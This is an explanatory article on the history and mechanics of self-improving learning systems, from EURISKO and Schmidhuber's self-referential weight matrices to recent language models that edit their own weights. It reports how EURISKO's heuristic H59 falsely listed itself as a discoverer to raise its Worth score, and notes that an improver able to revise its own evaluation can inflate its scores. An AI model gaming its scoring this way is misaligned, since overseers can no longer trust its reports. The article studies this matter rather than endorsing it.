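# Self-improving learners: from theoretical designs to working machine learning systems

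## What a self-improving learner is

A self-improving learner is a computer system that changes the way it learns as well as what it knows. Researchers have worked on such systems since the late 1970s. The early ones were collections of hand-written rules that could rewrite some of their own rules. Later ones include neural networks that adapt within a single input, training procedures found by automated search, and coding agents that edit their own source code. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good extrapolated the idea to an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

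Researchers use the vocabulary of self-improvement loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions. The announcement of a workshop at ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, describes recursive self-improvement as already moving into deployed systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Both statements can be true because the workshop's definition includes any agent that rewrites its code or prompts, while the paper's definition is much stricter.

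### Networks, losses and agents

Most of these systems contain a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

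A network with one weight shows the whole procedure. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight w, the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error, used here as the loss, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a small step size, say 0.1, so w becomes 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. The formula that turned the error into a new weight is called an update rule. A person chose the rule and the step size, and neither changes during ordinary training.

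In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward instead of being given the right answers. The update rule makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and with further training it can answer questions and write programs.

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Most current agents combine a language model with a scaffold, the ordinary code that supplies tools, memory and a working procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by whether lasting changes are made to the model's parameters or to the scaffold. Retraining parameters is slow and expensive, while editing a scaffold is quick and easy to undo. Notes that the agent discards when a task ends don't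 count as either kind of change.

### Learning, learning to learn, and improving the improver

Under the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. An image classifier that needs 1,000 labelled examples to recognise a new kind of object reliably meets this definition, because it improves over those examples. But if it needs another 1,000 for each further kind of object, it is learning new tasks without getting better at learning them.

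Meta-learning uses experience on many tasks to improve how a system learns a new one. It needs two nested loops, the inner of which learns one task. The outer loop measures the inner loop's performance across many tasks and adjusts part of it, such as the starting weights or the update rule. After this training, a classifier might need only 100 examples to learn a new kind of object.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on metalearning since the 1980s, defines it more strictly. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) distinguishes "true" metalearning from merely reusing old training on a new data set and from tuning a few settings. He requires the learning algorithm itself to be written in a general programming language, with instructions that can modify that same algorithm. Such a system is a self-referential learner, meaning that the part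 it can modify includes the procedure that makes the modifications. Most researchers use "meta-learning" for the wider class, and the wider sense is more useful for comparing systems.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. For the classifier that needs 100 examples, a fixed outer loop might halve the number each time it runs, giving 50, 25 and then about 12. A recursive improver might divide the number by two, then three, then four, giving 50, about 17 and about 4. The two are indistinguishable after one round because both reach 50.

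The growing factor is a clear illustration but a poor test. The number of examples cannot fall below one, so the factor has to shrink eventually even if the improver keeps getting better. The factor can also grow when the improver hasn't improved, for instance because someone bought more computers between rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better comparison, in which the old and new improvers get the same starting learner and the same resources, and the results are tested independently. If both start from the 50-example classifier, and the old improver cuts the number of examples needed to 25 while the new one cuts it to 17, the improver itself has improved.

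Han and colleagues write the underlying process as two equations. Let x be the learner (what the system can do), φ the improver (how it selects experience, builds feedback and accepts changes) and D the experience from one round:

- next x = U(φ, x, D)
- next φ = R(φ, x, D)

The first equation describes learning, and U is the update that the current improver carries out. In the second, R is whatever revises the improver, φ. If the improver is fixed, the second equation leaves φ unchanged. Recursion begins when the revised φ is used in the first equation for the next round of learning.

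*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. One version of the agent adds a lasting instruction to run the tests first. This changes its behaviour but not how it learns. A second version rewrites the rule that selects examples for its next training run, so that more of them show missed tests being corrected. This changes how it will learn. A third version rewrites the procedure that proposes such selection rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidates. Pu and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that make this third kind of change and keep using the result.

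The two surveys appeared in the same month and would classify the middle version differently. Han and colleagues count a system as recursive in its mechanism if it revises part of its own training process and trains with the revision, even if whatever wrote the revision stays fixed, but Pu and colleagues do not. They disagree about which procedures a system must revise to count as recursive, and more evidence about any particular system will not resolve that. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a level that a system built by any method might reach, including meta-learning. That seems right, and it means we can tell little from a method's name about how far the recursion goes.

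### Four questions to ask of any system

It is more informative to describe a system than to argue over its label. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What can the system change?
2. What stays fixed?
3. How does a change get accepted?
4. Does the changed system become better at making further changes?

A system can modify itself without improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adopts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification, which puts self-modification on its lowest level, with polymorphic viruses as the example. These viruses rewrite their own code without necessarily getting better at anything. The answer to the first question depends more on what a component does than on what it is made of. For example, a prompt with instructions for fixing a bug is part of an agent's skill, while one with instructions for choosing training data is part of its way of learning.

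The fixed part of a self-improving learner is easy to overlook because papers tend to describe the parts that change. In Pu and colleagues' example, someone outside the system chose the objective, the acceptance criteria and the computing budget, and these stay the same in every version of the agent, including the recursive one.

An acceptance test is the check that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. It may be a benchmark score, a record of reward over time, or a mathematical proof, as in Schmidhuber's later design for a "Gödel machine". The system will accumulate whatever the test rewards. Pu and colleagues point out that when the improving procedure can also revise the evaluation, a higher score may mean only that the measure has changed.

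The last question is the hardest to answer because it requires the matched comparison between old and new improvers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in limited settings, systems have improved how they produce updates, but that existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

### EURISKO

All four questions already apply to EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and built at Stanford University. It was winning tournaments by 1981. EURISKO worked with heuristics, rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains that the program stored every heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so heuristics could examine and modify other heuristics. Each concept had a score called Worth, between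 0 and 1,000.

In one episode, a EURISKO heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another heuristic added the task of generalising it to the program's agenda. The program produced a variant by changing an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The variant looked relevant to far more situations than H12 did but proved useful in no more of them, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake and tracked how each performed. One that survived was a rule never to replace "and" with "or" in that position. EURISKO had learned something about how to modify heuristics, which goes beyond ordinary learning.

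EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Much of its advantage came from loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

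The same kind of search found a loophole in EURISKO itself. H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat monitored it and found that whenever the program recorded a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. This is an early case of a self-improving system exploiting its own scoring, and the first in this history. It required no intention to cheat, because EURISKO generated many variants of its rules and kept those that scored high, and editing the credit record was an easy way to raise a score.

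Lenat found this type of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify, which made EURISKO more reliable by limiting its ability to change itself. Another runaway heuristic, which recommended eliminating all machine-made heuristics, needed no fix because it happened to be among the first the program eliminated.

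EURISKO had other limits that were less visible from outside. Lenat had stored its control loop as editable data so that the program could improve it, but every attempt ended in bugs. The acceptance test also depended partly on Lenat. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those that looked good. He credited the tournament win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO.

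Some evidence suggests that EURISKO got better at improving itself. A simulation of biological evolution progressed rapidly when heuristics that the program had derived from experience guided which traits should mutate together, but hardly at all with random mutation. The largest gain, however, came from redesigning the heuristics' code. At first, applying heuristics to other heuristics gave terrible results "time after time", because each one consisted of large blocks of code, which small random edits nearly always break. Over six years Lenat split those blocks into many specialised fields, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful rules. EURISKO proposed some of the new fields itself, roughly one for every seven heuristics it found, but the idea of splitting the code was Lenat's. Outsiders could not check much of this for decades because,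 according to the forum LessWrong, the code stayed unreleased until Lenat's death in 2023.

### A stack of meta-levels

EURISKO was one of the inspirations for Schmidhuber's (1987) diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*. Schmidhuber argued that no small set of fixed algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should instead treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. According to Ren and colleagues, he also objected that EURISKO depended on its user to judge results and prune bad heuristics, and had no reliable way of its own to assign credit.

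One of the thesis's proposals starts from genetic programming, a method that keeps a population of programs, scores them on a task, and copies the better ones with random changes. The rules for making those changes are also programs, so a second population can evolve them. A third can evolve the rules that change the second, and so on, hence the "Meta-Meta-Meta" in the thesis's subtitle. Each added level makes one more procedure modifiable, but the procedure at the top remains fixed.

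Adding levels therefore always leaves one part fixed. Schmidhuber instead applied a strategy to itself, so that the same code solves tasks and revises the code that does the revising. His thesis sketched such learning mechanisms, and he implemented a small self-modifying language to try the idea.

Schmidhuber conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers available were clearly too weak to make one likely. Lenat's experience suggests why. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program had to generate and test perhaps a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic. If each further level multiplied the work by ten, three levels of improvement would take a thousand times as much work as testing a single idea.

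## Networks that change their own weights

In his thesis, Schmidhuber proposed replacing the stack of meta-levels with one piece of code that revises itself. A few years later he applied the idea to neural networks. In an ordinary network, the update rule is separate from the weights, so changing the weights cannot alter it. A network that could read and write its own weights could run its own update rule and then revise that rule.

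### The 1993 weight matrix

In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity back in as input. He added four things to the usual design:

1. Evaluation inputs carry the network's latest errors, the differences between the target outputs and the actual ones.
2. Every connection has an address, a binary number. A network with 1,000 connections needs addresses of 10 bits.
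3. One group of output units spells out an address, and the weight stored there arrives at a special input one step later.
4. A second group, called mod, spells out the address of a weight to change. One more output, Δ, gives the amount to add.

Every connection then follows the same write equation:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Here adr(w) is the connection's address, and the double bars measure its distance from the address output by the mod units. The function g equals 1 at distance zero and is close to zero at every other distance. If the mod units output 0, 1, 1, 0, the connection with address 0110 is at distance zero, so its weight changes by the full Δ. The connection with address 0111 is at distance 1, so its weight barely changes. The connections leading into the mod and Δ units also have addresses, so the network can change the weights that control how it changes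 its weights.

Gradient descent trains only the initial weights. The network changes its own weights as it runs through a training sequence, and the total error over the sequence measures how good the initial weights were. In a companion paper, *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, Schmidhuber (1993) acknowledged that the final weights are "essentially thrown away" after each sequence. He suggested testing them against the best earlier weights and keeping the winner, which would have given the system an acceptance test for lasting changes. He also wrote that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", because the system must not be able to change the rule that favours good evaluations. The error measure, the write equation and the outer gradient descent stay fixed.

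Schmidhuber claimed only that, given enough units and time, such a network could in principle compute any computable mapping from its weights and errors to changes in its weights. It could therefore change the way it changes itself, and so on. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Schmidhuber conceded that the error surface has many local minima, settings that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. He called the paper a thought experiment and left experiments for later.

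He also conceded that training requires a lot of computation, on the order of n² log n operations per time step for n connections. The training procedure must track how every current weight depends on every initial weight, which takes n² numbers, and updating each number involves a sum over the bits of an address. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 connections needs about 10 million operations per step. One with a million connections needs about 20 trillion, whereas running an ordinary network of that size takes about a million multiplications per step. Storing the n² numbers for the larger network would take four terabytes at four bytes each.

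### Fast weights and linear attention

Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers, first published in 1991, change weights at runtime with less computation. They use two networks. Gradient descent trains the slow one, whose outputs rewrite the weights of the fast one as each input arrives. The slow weights stay fixed at runtime, so the system as a whole is not self-referential.

The slow network can update the whole fast weight matrix W in a single write, instead of picking out connections one by one. It produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and adds their outer product to W. That means multiplying each entry of v by each entry of k and adding the result to the weight in the matching row and column. To read the matrix, the slow network produces a third list, the query q, and the output is W times q.

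The Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also uses keys, values and queries. Its attention mechanism compares the current query with the keys of all earlier positions and returns a blend of their values. Standard Transformers pass the comparisons through an exponential function, softmax, to set the proportions of the blend. Linear Transformers leave it out. In the simplest case their output is the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·q) over the earlier positions i, and because q is the same in every term it can move outside the sum:

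Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a matrix built from outer products, which is what a fast weight programmer stores. Imanol Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, published this equivalence in 2021.

Researchers disagree about how much credit the early work on fast weights deserves. Schmidhuber names the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg as the first to explicitly emphasize rapidly changing connections, in 1981. He claims to have built the first system that learned to control them end to end by gradient descent. He also points out that his 1993 work on outer products already discussed learning "internal spotlights of attention". Others usually cite Ashish Vaswani and colleagues (2017) for the Transformer and Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) for its linear form. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already connected fast weights with attention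 to the recent past in 2016.

The algebra is easy to check and supports Schmidhuber's priority for the mechanism. It does not extend to softmax attention, which has to keep all the earlier keys and values because it cannot compress them into one fixed-size matrix. Other people developed the standard Transformer and showed that it works at scale.

### A version that runs

A drawback of adding outer products is that if the same key comes up twice, the matrix stores the sum of both values. DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer from 2021, instead uses the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960. DeltaNet reads the value the matrix already returns for the key, then writes a fraction of the difference between that and the new value.

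For example, if a matrix has a single row, (0.2, 1.0), it returns 0.2 for the key (1, 0). With a new value of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the update adds half of the 0.8 difference to the first weight, and the row becomes (0.6, 1.0). Repeating the write raises the first weight to 0.8, then 0.9, approaching the target of 1.0. Plain addition at the same rate would give 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7, and the weight would keep growing.

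Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged DeltaNet's slow and fast networks into one matrix. For each input x, it carries out four steps:

- y, k, q, β = W(t−1) φ(x)
- v̄ = W(t−1) φ(k)
- v = W(t−1) φ(q)
- W(t) = W(t−1) + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ makes the entries of a list positive and scales them to sum to one, σ maps a number to the range 0 to 1, and ⊗ is the outer product. In the first line, the matrix produces the layer's output y together with a key, a query and a learning rate for its own update. The second and third lines compute the matrix's responses to the key and the query. The last line uses the delta rule to move the response to the key towards the response to the query. In the worked example, the target of 1.0 came from outside, but with a query of (0, 1) the matrix would have supplied the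 same target from its second weight.

The update applies to every row of the matrix, including the rows that will produce the next key, query and learning rate. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix W(0). The four equations and the outer training procedure stay fixed, and the image-processing layers that feed the matrix are fixed at runtime. The changes to the matrix last until the end of a sequence or game.

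Irie and colleagues compared the self-referential matrix with DeltaNet, whose slow weights apply the same learning procedure to every task. They first tested both on few-shot learning, in which a system sees a few labelled images from each of five new classes and has to classify another. Their scores were similar. With five examples per class from Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the self-referential matrix scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. With one example per class, both scored 47.0%. MAML, an established method that trains starting weights for later gradient descent, scored 63.1% with five examples.

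The self-referential matrix was more accurate than DeltaNet when the task changed midway. The models classified a stream of handwritten characters that switched without warning to Mini-ImageNet photographs. On the photographs, the self-referential matrix averaged 53.3% accuracy and DeltaNet 50.4%. Both began at about 21% on the first photograph of each class, close to chance for five classes. By the tenth, the self-referential matrix had reached 58.0% and DeltaNet 54.8%, so the advantage came from learning faster after the switch.

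The third test used six computer games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. One agent learned all six games on 200 training levels each and then played levels it had never met:

| Model | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Same model without self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Feedforward network | 22.5 | 16.4 |

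The scores are normalised and multiplied by 100. On new levels, the spread across runs and level sets was 1.6 to 1.9 points, so the lead over DeltaNet is weak evidence, but the lead over the version without self-modification is much stronger. The self-modifying model is almost the same size as that version, so extra parameters cannot explain the lead. When Irie and colleagues reset the weight changes at fixed intervals instead of carrying them through a whole game, the score on new levels fell to 16.1. The design was also practical to run, processing about 1,700 game steps per second compared with DeltaNet's 2,300.

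### Hope and the problem of stability

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) applied self-modification to language modelling. They treat a model and its training procedure as a set of nested learning problems, each updated at its own frequency. Their architecture, Hope, combines a self-modifying module with a chain of memory blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. They cite both the 1993 design and the 2022 matrix as inspirations for the module.

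The module replaces the single matrix with several small networks. One stores content, while the others produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and a retention factor that controls how quickly old content fades. Each generates its own training target and changes as text comes in. The query projection and the form of the update stay fixed. Outer training sets the initial state of each network.

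Hope, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 58.0% across eight language and common-sense tests. Titans, an earlier architecture from the same group with a memory that updates while reading, averaged 56.8%, and a Transformer baseline averaged 53.4%. Hope adds both self-modification and the chain of memory blocks to Titans, so we can't tell from these scores how much self-modification contributed. But on a test of retrieving one of several marked items from a text of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), Hope scored 14.8% and Titans 8.2%, while the Transformer, which keeps the whole text available, scored 61.4%.

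A network whose weights set the size of their own next change can also run out of control. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, ran into this when they adapted Hope's module to images. They showed that each step multiplies a memory M by a factor that depends on the retention α, the step size η, the key k and the value v. With single numbers in place of vectors, the update is:

new M = M · (α − ηk² − η(k − v)k)

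With α = 0.9, η = 1, k = 1 and v = −1, the factor is 0.9 − 1 − 2 = −2.1. If those values persisted, the memory would grow more than 1,600-fold in ten steps, and the oversized memories would then produce the next keys, values and step sizes.

Peng and colleagues cap the step size according to the gap between key and value. Here the cap is about 0.05, which lowers the factor to 0.75, so the memory shrinks. They proved that their full set of controls prevents the memories from growing along a scan of the image. Without the cap, training broke down numerically early on. VisionHOPE therefore adds another part that the network cannot alter, a limit on self-modification. The query projection is also fixed, and all the memories return to their learned starting values for each new image.

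### How many levels of learning?

Irie and colleagues repeat the claim from the 1990s that such a network can, in principle, learn to learn to learn, and so on without end. The equations permit this, but whether a trained network uses the extra levels is an empirical question. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the claim.

Some evidence suggests that these networks benefit from adapting how they learn while they are running. The result on the changing image stream suggests this, but DeltaNet differs from the self-referential matrix in more than one respect. Peng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by retraining VisionHOPE with some of its memories frozen within each image. The full model classified 82.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.0% with the memories that set the learning rate and retention frozen, 81.9% with those that produce keys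 and values frozen, and 81.7% with both pairs frozen. Adapting the learning procedure to each image therefore added only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

For a further level, the network would have to benefit from changing how its learning procedure changes. An experiment could test this by letting the learning rate keep adapting but fixing the step size with which it adapts. Freezing a whole memory cannot test this, because it removes both kinds of change together. The 2022 matrix suits this experiment because it already produces separate learning rates for its four parts. The test stream should switch tasks often in some stretches and rarely in others, so that a learner could gain by changing how quickly it adjusts its learning rate. If the network with an adjustable step size then beat an equally large one with a fixed step size on streams unlike those in training, the extra level would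 be useful.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Irie and colleagues left tasks designed to measure self-improvement for future work. Behrouz and colleagues did vary the number of levels in Hope, and found that more levels helped a model learn two new languages in succession. Those levels were memory blocks with different update frequencies, so the result concerns how well a model retains what it has learned.

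### Language models that edit themselves

In all of these networks, the changes disappear when the input ends. Since 2025, several groups have had language models produce lasting changes to their own weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes out implications of it. Standard fine-tuning (further gradient descent on selected data) then trains the model on what it wrote, and the updated model answers questions without access to the passage. SEAL is meta-learning with a fixed outer loop, in which reinforcement learning rewards the material that led to better answers, so the model gets better at writing material to learn from.

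Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a more powerful model. In a second experiment, the model chose training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 20% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after, though settings chosen by people still did better. These figures come from only eight puzzles with five attempts each (8 successes before and 29 after), and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve under the right settings.

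*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Gradient descent still determines how each weight changes.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights without gradient descent. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming session in which to write changes. The model could run itself 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal activity. The software blocked gradient calculations and edits to the input embedding, the last normalisation and the output layer. Before submission, the software tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to submit or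 withdraw it.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer descended from DeltaNet, and raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer answers hit the length limit after the edit. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, 80.5% of answers had hit the limit, although 96% of the finished ones were right. The edit therefore probably helped the model finish in time more than it improved its reasoning.

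Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-parameter model also partly repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy on text problems from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. These results are good evidence that a large enough model can diagnose faults in its own weights. The process was not recursive, however, because every session started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself.

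*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SELFWRITE, a system in which a model repeatedly edited its own weights. In each generation, the current model wrote eight candidate edits. The system merged the edit that most improved performance on 500 hidden problems, if any did, and the edited model wrote the next set. The hidden problems, the editing tools and the limits on the size of an edit stayed the same throughout.

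Over five generations, the gains on the hidden problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 percentage points. With four answers to each problem, a gain of 0.10 points is two extra correct answers out of 2,000. Choosing the best of eight candidates on the same problems each time also favours candidates that score well by luck. Accuracy on the separate test set, a fairer measure, rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for that gain.

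They write that the editor improves together with the model it edits. Their results do not test this claim, because a model that solves more mathematics problems need not be better at editing weights. Shrinking gains would not refute the claim either, since the easiest improvements may have come first. Later editors could also draw on the programs and scores of earlier ones. The matched comparison that Han and colleagues propose would test the claim if the original and fourth-generation models edited the same weights with the same record of past attempts.

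## Learning inside a fixed network

A network can also learn while all its weights stay frozen. A recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next, and these can hold what the network has learned about the current task. The weights then work like a fixed program for learning, with the activations as its memory.

In the earlier one-weight example, a step of gradient descent raised w from 1 to 2.6. A fixed network can make the same update if it stores w as a signal circulating in a loop. Its connections multiply the signal by the input, compare the result with the right answer and add the correction of 1.6 to the signal, so the stored value changes while the connections stay the same. Cotter and Conwell described fixed-weight learning networks in 1990.

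### Training a network to learn

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used gradient descent to find such networks automatically. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, their paper from the same year, argued that any recurrent network is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one if its weights are random. Gradient descent on the weights should therefore improve the learning algorithm they encode.

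They tried several kinds of recurrent network, and only the long short-term memory (LSTM) fully succeeded. An LSTM contains memory cells, each with a loop of weight exactly 1, so a stored value does not fade. Gates control when new information enters a cell. In the simplest experiment, the network had to learn Boolean functions, which take two true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false answer. There are 16 of them. Training went as follows:

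1. The program picks one of the functions at random.
2. The network receives 256 random inputs, one at a time. With each input it also receives the correct answer to the previous one.
3. The program adds up the network's errors, then switches to another function.
4. After many functions, gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the total error.

The delay in step 2 prevents the network from copying the answer it is supposed to give. Memorising one function doesn't help either, because the function keeps changing. The network can reduce its total error only by working out the current function from the examples it has seen so far.

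Training took 800 passes through 25,600 examples, or about 20 million examples in all. The trained network needed only about ten examples to learn a function. That is close to the minimum, since it takes 8.3 random examples on average for all four possible inputs to come up. Younger and colleagues found that four memory cells in the network stored the current function as a four-digit binary number, which is just enough to distinguish 16 functions.

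A larger LSTM learned quadratic functions of two variables from about 35 examples, though six well-chosen examples would in principle be enough to determine their six unknown coefficients. One of the network's internal signals shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. Younger and colleagues believed this gave early errors more influence and sped up learning. People often set the step size in gradient descent by hand to shrink in a similar way.

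There is little evidence that the learned algorithm beats ordinary training. In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017), who had supervised Hochreiter, wrote that the learned algorithm learned quadratic functions faster than backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network. He gave no figures, and Younger and colleagues reported none for ordinary training on the same functions. A fair comparison should also count the 25,000 training passes that produced the quadratic learner, which are worthwhile only if there are many such functions to learn.

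### From right answers to rewards

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) extended the design to reinforcement learning. Their networks receive the previous action and the reward it earned instead of the previous correct answer. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, over many tasks. Within each task the weights stay constant, and the network's changing activations carry out a second, faster kind of reinforcement learning, hence the name RL².

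Both groups tested the idea on bandit problems, named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly between several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. Suppose there are two arms and 100 pulls. Arm A has paid out on three of four pulls, and arm B is untried. If every payout rate was equally likely at the start, the best estimate is 0.67 for A and 0.5 for B, so trying B lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.17. But B has a one-in-three chance of paying out more than 67% of the time, and with 96 pulls left that would be well worth knowing. On the last pull the information would be useless, so A is the better choice.

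A good bandit player needs to know the wins and losses on each arm and the number of pulls remaining. Wang and colleagues gave their LSTM only its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull, so it had to keep track of past wins and losses in its activations. They trained it on 20,000 two-armed bandits, froze the weights and tested it on 300 new ones. The network lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, a method with stronger guarantees of optimality. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would have done worse. Without the reward input, the network did no better than chance.

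Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls. Their results include these average total rewards:

| Problem | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that, in theory, a fully trained RL² network imitates the best possible strategy for its range of tasks. On the largest problem, the network clearly fell short of this. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it then matched that method's rewards. The network could therefore run a better learning algorithm than the one that training in the outer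 loop had produced.

The learned algorithms can also exploit patterns that general-purpose methods miss. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but the size of its payment revealed which arm paid 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, earning 20.55 on average. Searching the ten arms one by one would earn about 11 over the same five pulls.

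This specialisation can make networks worse at other tasks. Networks trained on pairs of bandit arms whose payout rates always added up to 1 learned to infer one rate from the other, but they did worse on arms with independent payout rates than networks trained on such arms.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let the payout rates drift, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. When rates change quickly, old results soon become misleading, so a good learner should give more weight to recent ones. The frozen network's choices fitted a higher learning rate in the fast-changing episodes, and it beat a simple learner with the best single fixed learning rate. The network adjusted its own learning rate without changing any weights, but training in the outer loop had prepared it to do so by including both kinds of episode.

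### Learning a starting point instead

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and uses the outer loop to find good starting weights for it. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave it two levels. With θ for the starting weights and Lᵢ for the loss on task i, they are:

- inner loop: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)
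- outer loop: θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and α and β are step sizes. The inner loop takes a gradient step on one task. The outer loop then measures the loss after that step and changes the starting weights to reduce it, which requires differentiating through the inner gradient step.

An example with one weight shows why this differs from ordinary training on all the tasks together. Suppose the loss is θ² on task A and 4(θ − 3)² on task B, and α is 0.1. Ordinary training settles at θ = 2.4, close to B's best value of 3, because the same error adds four times as much loss on B as on A. MAML settles at 0.6, closer to A's best value of 0, because one gradient step covers 80% of the distance to B's best value but only 20% of the distance to A's. After one step on each task, the combined loss is 1.15 when starting from 0.6 and 3.74 when starting from 2.4.

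Finn and colleagues report that MAML classified images from a few examples more accurately than recurrent learners did. MAML can also keep improving on a new task with more gradient steps. But it cannot discover a new learning procedure, because a person has chosen gradient descent. RL² can in principle learn any procedure that its network can run.

### GPT-3 and in-context learning

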